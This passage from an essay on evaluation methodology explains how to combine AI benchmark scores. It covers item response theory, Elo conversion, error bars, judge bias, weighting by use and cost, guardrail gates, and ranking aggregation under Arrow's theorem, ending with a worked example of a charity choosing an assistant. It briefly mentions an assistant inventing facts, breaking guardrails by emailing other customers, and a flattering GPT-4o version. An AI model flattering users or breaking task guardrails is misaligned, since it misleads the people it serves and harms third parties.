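A rise of 20 points on WeirdML therefore reflects the same capability gain as 47 points on ARC-AGI. The curve also flattens near 0% and 100%, so going from 95% to 99% on a benchmark takes as much added capability as going from 50% to 84%. If the two halves in the five-model example had equal slopes, B's lead on the user half would be nearly four times A's lead on the academic half. With a plain average it is ten times as large, and with z-scores the two leads are equal.

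Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and reports a 90% interval for each model. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the other models' intervals are relative to those two. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, so none of the five models in the example would qualify.

The main advantage of item response theory is that models don't all have to be run on the same tests. Artificial Analysis uses it in its Progress Index to compare models released years apart, and publishes a weighted index separately.

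The main drawback is that the formula assumes a single capability explains every score. Model A is strong on academic questions and weak on user tasks, and the formula can only treat that pattern as noise. Zhu's finding that three factors predict economic benchmarks slightly better than a plain average suggests that such patterns contain real information. The evaluator also cannot directly give more weight to tests that matter more to users, because the data determine how much each benchmark affects the result.

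Capability estimates can also shift when the set of models changes. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* contrasts Epoch AI's index with ADeLe, a method that rates the demands of each question. Adding other models to the evaluation doesn't change a model's ADeLe scores.

### Converting an Elo rating

Artificial Analysis has to combine an Elo rating with percentages in its Intelligence Index. The rating comes from AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from simulated business projects. It combines pairwise judgements of analysis and presentation with rubric results, which Artificial Analysis turns into artificial head-to-head matches. The company converts the rating with

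component score = (Elo − 500) / 2000,

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 500 or below becomes 0, and 2,500 or above becomes 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort, which the company fixes at 1,000, gets 0.25.

Within those limits, an extra 100 Elo points adds 0.05, or 5 points on a 100-point scale. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so this adds 0.75 points to the overall index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10%, so a model would need to improve by 7.5 percentage points there, or 225 more correct answers out of 3,000, to raise the index by the same amount.

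These exchange rates depend on the divisor, 2,000. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead, 100 Elo points would add 1.5 points to the index. That would raise the rating's effective weight while its nominal weight stayed at 15%.

The conversion also counts a 100-point gain the same anywhere between the limits. The score could instead be the predicted chance of beating a fixed opponent rated 1,000. Going from 1,000 to 1,100 would then add 14 percentage points, but going from 2,000 to 2,100 would add only about 0.1. That score would suit a company that wants to know whether a new assistant beats its current one, but it would barely separate the top assistants.

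When Artificial Analysis adds a model, it freezes the model's rating for the index, so models added later don't change that rating's contribution. The scale can still change, though. In June 2026 the company set human experts at 1,000 on its version of GDPval, and in September it switched to setting a DeepSeek model at 1,600. A conversion formula written for the first scale would give misleading results on the second.

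### Sampling error

A composite score also inherits the uncertainty of its components. If a test has n independent tasks and a model passes a share p of them, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At a 50% pass rate, this is about 5.2 percentage points for 91 tasks and 0.9 for 3,000 questions. AA-Briefcase reports a rating instead of a pass rate, so the first figure only illustrates how much 91 pass-or-fail tasks can show. For a composite of two independent halves with fixed weights,

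SE = √(w₁² × SE₁² + w₂² × SE₂²).

If the two halves are weighted equally, their average has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Nearly all of that error comes from the user-story half, so adding academic questions, however many, would hardly reduce it.

Changing the weights can also reduce the error. The most precise composite weights each half by 1/SE², which gives the academic half about 97% and lowers the standard error to 0.9. This is equivalent to pooling all 3,091 items as if they were interchangeable, which would make sense if both halves measured the same thing. Here, the 97% only reflects how many academic questions the evaluator included, so precision can't determine how important each half is.

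Scaling can also magnify chance differences. In the five-model example, the academic scores have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If the academic half had only 500 questions, a score of 90% would have a standard error of 1.3 points, so the differences between models might be mostly chance. Z-scores would still give those differences half of the nominal weight in the combined score.

### Related tasks and small samples

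The standard error formula assumes independent tasks, but AA-Briefcase's 91 tasks come from only four scenarios. An error about one project may cause a model to fail many of that project's tasks. If each scenario has m tasks and results within a scenario have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With about 23 tasks per scenario and a correlation of just 0.1, AA-Briefcase's standard error rises from 5.2 points to about 9, and the standard error of the equal average rises from 2.7 to 4.7.

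Real benchmarks show effects of this size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. An evaluator therefore usually learns more from adding tasks in new scenarios than from adding the same number in existing ones.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found in simulations that the usual methods fail on small test sets. With 100 independent questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model passes 20 tasks out of 20, the usual interval has zero width, as if the true pass rate were certainly 100%. For the same result, the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent pass-or-fail tasks, runs from 84% to 100%. For small sets of related tasks, even Miller's adjustment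 gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that represented the groups worked well.

### Repeated runs and paired comparisons

A model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Averaging several runs reduces this variation but not the error from having sampled only some of the possible tasks. In Miller's example, where the chance of passing a task is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, averaging K runs multiplies the variance by (1 + 2/K)/3. On that assumption, five runs of 91 tasks would lower the standard error from 5.2 to 3.6 points, and no number of runs could bring it below 3.0. Treating the 455 runs as 455 separate tasks would give 2.3, which is too small.

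*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends running each problem two or three times in a pilot, using the results to decide whether more runs are worthwhile, and spending the remaining budget on new problems. This advice comes from coding tasks with automatic checks and may not apply to conversations or tasks with an LLM judge.

Repeated runs are more valuable for comparing two models on the same tasks. A hard task is usually hard for both models, so much of the task-sampling error cancels out when the evaluator compares results task by task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the evaluator compares only the two models' averages, they need to be about 11 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging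 many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, Wang found that noise between runs was usually larger than the task-sampling error left after comparing results task by task.

Small user-story tests can detect only large differences. Under Miller's illustrative assumptions, 91 independent tasks run once would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 20 points. Running each task five times would lower the detectable gap to about 12 points. Detecting a gap of 3 points would take nearly 1,000 questions, even if repeated runs of a question always gave the same score.

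### Judge error

More tasks reduce random grading mistakes but not consistent ones. Suppose an LLM judge passes 90% of the good responses and 20% of the bad ones. If p is the true pass rate, the judge will report

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p).

Model A's true pass rate of 30% on the user half becomes 41%, and model B's 70% becomes 69%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 28, which cuts B's lead in the plain average from 18 points to 12. A's four-point lead on the academic half now offsets a seventh of B's lead on the user half, up from a tenth.

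If people check a sample of the judge's decisions, the evaluator can estimate the two error rates and use them to solve for p. The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with every model. This assumption fails if the judge favours its own responses. Checking only a sample also adds sampling error.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined a sample of 84 errors, and each of three LLM judges repeated at least 80 of them, so a majority vote would have left most in place. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three judges but always assigns a given rubric check to the same one. A judge that is too strict on a check is therefore likely to be too strict with every model.

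### Reporting the error

Bean and colleagues, cited by Zhu, found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published guidance on error bars, *New Report*, which distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy needs wider error bars because the test questions are only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the test set without conclusive evidence that they differ on similar questions. A team that wants to know how an assistant will perform for future users needs the wider error bars.

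NIST also demonstrates mixed models, which separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. These models can give more precise estimates, but they rely on more assumptions about the data.

If the scaling depends on the models' scores, as it does with z-scores and ranks, the simple formula for the composite's standard error no longer applies. Resampling can take this into account:

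1. Draw scenarios at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until there are as many as before. Keep all the tasks and runs in each scenario together.
2. Draw academic questions in the same way, keeping related questions together.
3. Use the same draw for every model, then recalculate the scaled scores and the composites.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and report the middle 95% of the differences between each pair of models.

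With only four scenarios, this interval would probably still be too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling also understates uncertainty in small samples. The team would need more scenarios, or a Bayesian model with stated assumptions, before relying on a small lead.

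## Choosing the weights

Once the user-story tasks and academic benchmarks are scored on one scale, the evaluator has to decide how much each counts. An average with no stated weights gives every component equal weight.

### Weighting by use

One argument derives the weights from what people ask an assistant to do:

1. An evaluation should estimate the quality that users will get.
2. That quality is a sum over tasks, with each task counted as often as users request it.
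3. Each task's weight should therefore equal its share of requests.

The overall score is the sum of f × q over all tasks, where f is a task's share of requests and q is the assistant's score on it. In the log of 100,000 requests from the sampling plan, writing and editing would get a weight of 40% and high-stakes requests 1%. This rule is appealing because a team can measure frequencies instead of arguing about importance.

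Taken literally, the rule gives most academic benchmarks no weight, because hardly anyone asks an assistant a four-option law question. But the first premise concerns the quality users get, and they don't always notice it, as with the gardener's tax threshold. Requests for facts and explanations make up 30% of the log, so a knowledge test could reasonably stand in for much of that share. Including competition mathematics would require a similar argument, which would be hard to make for most assistants.

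The second premise is weaker. A plain sum counts a bad suggestion for a cat's name and bad advice about an overdose as equal losses. If high-stakes requests carry 1% of the weight, an assistant could fail all of them and lose only one point out of 100.

A sum over requests also favours people who send many of them. Suppose a programmer sends 100 requests a week and ten other people send five each. She is one of 11 users but sends two thirds of the requests. If the assistant scores 90 on her requests and 60 on everyone else's, its average is 80 per request and 63 per person. Neither average matches the score for any of the 11 people, so a team with distinct groups of users should calculate a score for each group.

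Finally, a log records what people ask of the assistant they have now. Suppose spreadsheet requests make up 20% of the log, and an assistant passes 30% of them and 90% of all other requests. Its score is 78. If disappointed users give up and spreadsheets fall to 5% of requests, the score rises to 87 although the assistant hasn't improved. A team can avoid this by keeping the weights fixed for a set period and reserving some weight for tasks that people in interviews say they would like help with.

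### Frequency times the cost of failure

The objection about high-stakes requests leads to an amended rule. If c is the cost of one failure on a task, the weight is

weight = f × c / (sum of f × c over all tasks).

The table applies it to the same log. P has the pass rates from the sampling example, and Q is a second assistant. The costs are invented and set relative to a failed writing task, which has a cost of 1.

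| Group | Share of requests | Cost of one failure | Amended weight | P passes | Q passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 40% | 1 | 14% | 90% | 85% |
| Facts and explanations | 30% | 2 | 21% | 90% | 88% |
| Technical and work problems | 24% | 3 | 26% | 80% | 78% |
| Everyday advice | 5% | 2 | 4% | 70% | 70% |
| High-stakes requests | 1% | 100 | 35% | 50% | 80% |

P leads Q by 86% to 83% when the weights are frequencies. With the amended weights, Q leads by 82% to 73%, because P fails high-stakes requests two and a half times as often as Q does.

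The team doesn't need to know exactly how much worse a high-stakes failure is than a bad letter. The ratio of 100 is an estimate, but if the other weights stay the same, Q is the better choice at any ratio above about 15. People who disagree over whether the ratio is 50 or 500 can therefore still agree on Q.

The team should include harm to people other than the user in the costs, and estimate those costs separately from the value of the work. The labour costs in *AlphaEval*, for example, measure only what a success saves. The amended weights put a third of the score on only 50 test tasks, so the team should add high-stakes tasks before relying on a small lead.

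### Equal weights

Many evaluations average their tests instead of choosing weights. HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), averages both kinds of test. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm* lists its five components: WildBench, MMLU-Pro, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), IFEval (instructions with checkable formats) and Omni-MATH (competition mathematics). Only WildBench uses real requests, so an equal average gives user tasks 20% of the weight and academic benchmarks 80%. Adding a second mathematics test would cut the weight of user tasks to 17%, even if nobody had decided that users mattered less.

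The leaderboard runs on the framework described in Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. The framework went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Stanford HAI's *Language Models are Changing AI. We Need to Understand Them* made the project's original case for broad evaluation, which was that an evaluation should represent several aims. An equal average of the tests includes several aims, but aims with more tests have more influence on the result.

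When benchmarks overlap, an equal average counts much the same ability many times. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analyses 16 systems on more than 50 benchmarks for agents and finds that one component accounts for 67.1% of the variation in benchmark scores. For single tasks, the share is only 32.0%. That could mean the tasks are more varied than the benchmark averages suggest, although single-task results also contain more noise.

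A team can limit the double counting by averaging the academic test scores before combining them with the user-story scores. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) get the same effect in *Vote'n'Rank* by giving each test a weight of 1 divided by the number of tests in its group. The team still has to choose the groups. If it split HELM Capabilities into one user group and one academic group, WildBench would get 50% of the weight and each academic test 12.5%.

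### Weights learned from preferences

Another approach is to find the weights that best reproduce people's preferences. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) learned a separate weight for every benchmark question. If x is a model's result on question m and w is that question's weight, the model's score is

S = sum of w_m × x_m.

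For each pair in which model i ranks above model j in the target preferences, the training adds a penalty of

log(1 + e^(−(S_i − S_j))).

The penalty is small when the preferred model scores much higher than the other and grows when it scores lower. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the total penalty.

The researchers had results for more than 4,000 open models on about 21,000 questions from five academic benchmarks. They learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on models with at least 70 billion parameters. For one measure of helpfulness, the unweighted questions ordered 54% of model pairs correctly, and the learned weights raised this to 78%. For a second measure, the learned weights reached only 62%, no better than the single task that best matched the preferences.

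Reward models scored the models' responses to IFEval's prompts, and no users took part directly. The experiment shows that academic questions can predict a reward model's ranking, which Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge is only a proxy for what people want.

The method also needs a lot of data. The best results took about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Some groups of about 20 models worked nearly as well, but the researchers found them by trying many groups and comparing the results, and had no reliable way to pick one in advance. A team with user-story scores for ten assistants can't estimate thousands of weights. It could estimate one, the split between the two halves, but even that estimate would be very uncertain.

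Gutierrez and colleagues themselves raise another objection, which is that anyone who already has a trustworthy ranking may not need the benchmark. Learned weights are most useful for predicting how people would rank new models, but they reproduce any faults in the preferences they were learned from. Weights learned from thumbs-ups in April 2025, for example, might have been higher for questions on which the flattering version of GPT-4o did well. The formula also allows negative weights, so a correct answer could lower a model's score.

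### Gates

All these rules let a good score on one task make up for a bad score on another, which a gate would prevent. Rofin and colleagues question whether letting scores offset each other is always acceptable.

AutomationBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs, has a gate in every task. The assistant works in simulated versions of business programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each task has objectives, which the assistant must make true, and guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true. A program checks both at the end. If the assistant broke any guardrail, it scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it completed.

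Suppose a task has four objectives, such as updating a customer's record and sending her a refund notice, and one guardrail against emailing any other customer. An assistant that completes three objectives and emails no other customer scores 75%. One that completes all four but also emails another customer scores zero because it broke the guardrail. An average of the five checks would give both assistants 80%.

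An assistant can make up for failing a gate inside one test by doing better on another. AutomationBench-AA has a weight of 5% in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. An assistant that breaks a guardrail on a fifth of its tasks and does the rest perfectly scores 80, which lowers its index score by one point. It can regain that point by scoring 10 percentage points higher on HLE-Diamond, a test of expert knowledge with a weight of 10%. A buyer who would never accept such an assistant needs a gate for the whole evaluation, such as a maximum rate of broken guardrails.

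It takes many tests to show that an assistant meets a strict limit. If it has no failures in n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which is 6% after 50 tests and 1% after 300. Gates also exaggerate small differences, because they can exclude one assistant and keep another whose failure rate is only slightly lower. They suit failures that no other benefit could excuse. Other failures can be penalized in the score according to their severity.

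### Separate scores with no total

An evaluator can also publish the component scores without combining them. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes profiles of this kind. Its ability scores are based on the difficulty of the questions a model can answer, so they don't reach a ceiling as success rates do.

Weights are unnecessary if one assistant is better on every component. Separate scores also suit a public evaluation whose readers have different needs. But a buyer who has to pick one assistant must still weigh the components against each other. If she does this without writing the weights down, nobody can check them, and she may not apply the same ones to every candidate.

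### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The weights in most published indexes come from expert judgement. Experts can consider costs and future uses that no log contains, but their choices reflect their idea of what matters. The Intelligence Index is a useful case because Artificial Analysis publishes all the weights and changed them substantially in 2026.

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 in June as a shift towards agentic tasks. The table compares it with version 5.0.1. Sorting the components into work-like and academic ones is a matter of interpretation. Artificial Analysis divides version 5.0.1 into knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, at 25% each.

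| | Version 4.1 | Version 5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Office and business tasks | GDPval-AA 20%, τ³-Bench Banking 14% | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding and computer tasks | Terminal-Bench 16% | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10%, Terminal-Bench-Science 15% |
| **Work-like total** | **50%** | **65%** |
| Academic tests | Humanity's Last Exam 12%, AA-Omniscience 12%, SciCode 8%, GPQA 6%, AA-LCR 6%, CritPt 6% | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10%, CritPt 10% |
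| **Academic total** | **50%** | **35%** |

The work-like share rose from 50% to 65%, but all the increase came from coding and computer tasks, which went from 16% to 40%. Office and business tasks fell from 34% to 25%. The rise also depends on classifying Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests research workflows in a command-line environment, as work-like. If it counts as academic, the work-like share stays at 50%.

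None of this work-like share comes from ordinary users' requests. Industry experts built AA-Briefcase, professionals wrote GDPval, and AutomationBench comes from Zapier, which sells workflow software. In AA-Briefcase, the assistant can't ask questions during a task and has to record its assumptions at the end, so the benchmark can't show whether it would have asked the tenant for her missing dates. A reader who wants to know how well an assistant serves people like the tenant should not treat the 65% as a user weight.

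Version 4.1 also dropped IFBench, a test of instruction following, because it was saturated. That makes sense for a ranking, but it would be a mistake for an estimate of the quality users get, because people still need assistants to follow instructions after every leading model has learned to do so.

Some of the weights are easier to defend. AA-Omniscience contributes 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. In the earlier example, model A (60% accuracy, 90% hallucination rate) would get 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 index points, and the more cautious model B (50% and 10%) would get 5 + 4.5 = 9.5.

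### Indexes for six professions

Artificial Analysis's *Capability Indexes Methodology* comes closer to weighting by use. It describes indexes for finance, strategy and operations, law, healthcare, engineering and economics, each with its own weights. The company bases the weights on how often each capability appears in the field's real tasks, using categories of work activities similar to O*NET's.

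The weights differ enough between fields to change which assistant ranks first. AutomationBench-AA makes up 35% of the strategy and operations index and 5% of the legal one, while questions testing knowledge of the field make up 25% and 30%. Suppose one assistant leads another by 20 points on AutomationBench-AA, trails by 20 on knowledge questions in both fields, and is equal on everything else. Overall, it leads by 2 points in strategy and operations and trails by 5 in law.

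These indexes also show that weighting by frequency leaves out how much harm a failure does. Avoiding hallucination has a weight of 15% in finance and law but 10% in healthcare, where the description mentions invented drug interactions and doses. An invented dose may be rarer than an invented figure in a spreadsheet, but it can do much more harm. If the weights also reflected harm, healthcare would probably have the highest of the three.

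The weights are more specific to each profession than the tests are. AA-Briefcase appears in all six indexes. In healthcare it represents work with patient records and pharmacies, and in law it represents case management and drafting. Its 91 tasks come from the same four business scenarios in every index, so better weights can't make it a test of pharmacy work.

### The break-even weight

When two assistants each lead on one half, the evaluator can calculate the weight at which they tie. Suppose X scores 80 on the academic half and 55 on the user half, and Y scores 70 and 62. If w is the weight of the user half,

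X's total = 80(1 − w) + 55w = 80 − 25w

Y's total = 70(1 − w) + 62w = 70 − 8w.

Y leads if 17w > 10, so w must be greater than about 0.59. In general, the break-even weight is X's academic lead divided by the sum of the two leads, here 10 / (10 + 7).

| Weight of the user half | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in HELM Capabilities | 75.0 | 68.4 |
| 50% | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| 65% | 63.8 | 64.8 |

An increase from 50% to 65%, like the one in the Intelligence Index's work-like share, would change the winner even if the assistants stayed the same.

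With the break-even weight, people only have to decide whether the user half deserves more than 59%, rather than agree on an exact weight such as 60% or 70%. The break-even weight depends on how points on the two halves are scaled. If an academic point is worth half as much as a user point, it falls to 42%. Sampling error in the scores also makes it uncertain. If Y's true lead on the user half could be anywhere from 2 to 12 points, the break-even weight could be anywhere from 83% down to 45%.

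### Combining rankings

An evaluator can avoid deciding what each test's points are worth by ranking the models on each test, then combining the rankings as if they were votes. In the Borda count, a voting method from the 18th century, the last model in each ranking gets 0 points, the next one up gets 1, and so on.

Suppose three tests rank the models A, B, C and two tests rank them B, C, A.

| Model | Points if only A and B take part | Points if C also takes part |
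|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 7 |
| C | – | 2 |

A beats B overall until C is added, and then B wins, even though A and B keep the same order on every test. C is worse than B on all five tests. It changes the result only because it ranks between B and A on two of them, which doubles B's lead in rank on those two tests.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this kind of problem has no complete solution. Applied to benchmarks with at least three models, his theorem shows that no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

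1. No single test decides every comparison regardless of the others.
2. If every test ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
3. The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tests order those two models.
4. The method produces a complete and consistent ranking for every possible combination of test rankings.

The Borda count violates the third condition. Simple majority voting on each pair of models satisfies it but can violate the fourth by producing a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

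Real rankings also change with the voting method. Rofin and colleagues re-ranked the 30 entries on GLUE, an older language benchmark, using several methods, and the human baseline rose by up to 13 places. They also started with two random entries, added the others one at a time and counted how often the order of the first two changed. On average, it changed about eight times with the Borda count and three times with Copeland's method, which ranks entries by how many rivals they beat and lose to in majority votes. It never changed with a plain average of scores, because an entry's average doesn't depend on the other entries.

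### Diversity against stability

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, but averages have a related weakness. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. They measured diversity by how much a benchmark's tests disagree about the order of the models, and sensitivity by how far the overall ranking can move after changes that should be irrelevant.

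Zhang and Hardt tested benchmarks that combine rankings by adding weaker models, a change that should be irrelevant to the order of the stronger ones. They started with the top 20% of models and searched the rest for the additions that would change the order of the top models the most. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model could move by half the length of the ranking or more.

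For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a test's correct answers with random ones. On average, this keeps the models in the same order on that test but brings their scores closer together, which has the same effect as lowering the test's weight. They were therefore searching for the weights that would change the overall ranking most.

The more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 among those that average scores and 0.61 among those that combine rankings. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six tests of different abilities, one model could move 45% of the length of a 100-model ranking even when every test kept at least half of its correct answers. These are worst cases that an algorithm searched for, so they don't show how much a typical change in weights would matter.

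If user-story tasks and academic benchmarks ranked assistants identically, any weights would give the same order, but one set of tests would add nothing to the ranking. The more the user-story tasks add, the more the ranking depends on their weight. This trade-off is hard to avoid in a combined evaluation. A combined score that is sensitive to the weights is a reason to report the range of results across different weights, since dropping the tests that disagree would only hide the problem.

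### A reply to the impossibility result

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond Arrow* that the fourth condition is too strong. A benchmark has to handle only the combinations of rankings that occur, not every possible one, and real rankings often have a structure that makes majority voting work.

One such structure is a line along which every measure has a single favourite point. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from a test on human ageing, with three models and three measures:

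- Accuracy ranks them B, A, C.
- Speed ranks them C, A, B.
- Brevity ranks them A, C, B.

If the models are arranged in the order B, A, C, each measure has one top-ranked model, and the rankings fall with distance from it in either direction. The top model is different on each measure, yet majority voting gives a consistent ranking in which A beats each of the others by two votes to one, and C beats B.

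The researchers then examined small groups of models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. This average overstates the method's consistency, because many of the cases combined several nearly identical measures of accuracy. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the ranking was consistent in 80.84% of cases, much closer to the random figure. In OpenML, a separate collection of 80 datasets, only 40 gave a consistent ranking.

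When it fails, Gordienko and colleagues suggest that the evaluator first check whether one model beats every other. If none does, she takes the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and uses her own priorities to choose from that group. On OpenML, 21 of the 40 remaining datasets had an overall winner, and on 18 of the other 19 the group excluded at least one model.

This is a good way to narrow a large field, but it doesn't remove the need for weights. Majority voting ignores the size of a lead, as ranks do. With only two components, one academic and one user, every disagreement is a tie. Giving the user component an extra vote would break the ties, but that component would then decide every comparison, which Arrow's first condition rules out. The evaluator therefore needs several components in each half, and the number in each acts as a weight, as it does in an equal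 average.

### A procedure for choosing an assistant

Suppose a housing charity wants an assistant for its clients, many of whom are in the same position as the tenant with the broken boiler. It could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the purpose, including who will use the assistant and what for. The charity finds that 80% of its clients' requests are for letters and practical help, and 20% are questions about housing law.
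2. Set the gates. The charity will reject any assistant that invents facts in more than 3% of letters, and it plans 300 test letters per candidate.
3. Fix the scales and weights before seeing any scores, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a favourite. Staff judge that a wrong answer about the law costs a client twice as much as a poor letter. The ratio is therefore 80 × 1 to 20 × 2, which gives two thirds of the weight to the user half and one third to an academic test of housing law.
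4. Run the tests, apply the gates, and remove any candidate that another one beats on both halves.
5. Vary the weights over the range that staff would be willing to defend, and see whether the winner changes.
6. Publish the component scores, gate results and weights along with the total.

The charity tests X, Y and two other assistants, and gets these results:

| Assistant | Letters with invented facts, out of 300 | Academic half | User half | Total |
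|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 66 | 58 | 60.7 |
| X | 2 | 80 | 55 | 63.3 |
| Y | 3 | 70 | 62 | 64.7 |
| Z | 21 | 88 | 71 | 76.7 |

Z has by far the highest total, but it invents facts in 7% of letters, so it fails the gate. The charity can be reasonably confident that the other three are within the limit. Y scores higher than V on both halves, so no choice of weights could put V first.

That leaves X and Y. Y leads by 1.3 points, and it stays ahead as long as a wrong legal answer is less than 2.8 times as bad as a poor letter. If some staff would put the figure at three, the charity can't choose on the weights alone. It could then either test both on more letters, because Y's lead on the user half may be partly chance, or choose the cheaper one.

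The same check is useful when there are more components. *BenchBench* (2024), a Python package from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, measures a benchmark's diversity and its sensitivity to irrelevant changes. A team that combines rankings should also remove the weakest candidates and recalculate, to see whether including them changes the order of the leaders.

Publishing the component scores lets other organisations reuse the results with their own weights. For example, a law clinic whose staff rewrite all the letters themselves might give the user-story tasks a weight of only 40%. It could apply that weight to the charity's figures and find that X leads by 70.0 to 66.8. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) goes further and publishes every request and response behind its scores.
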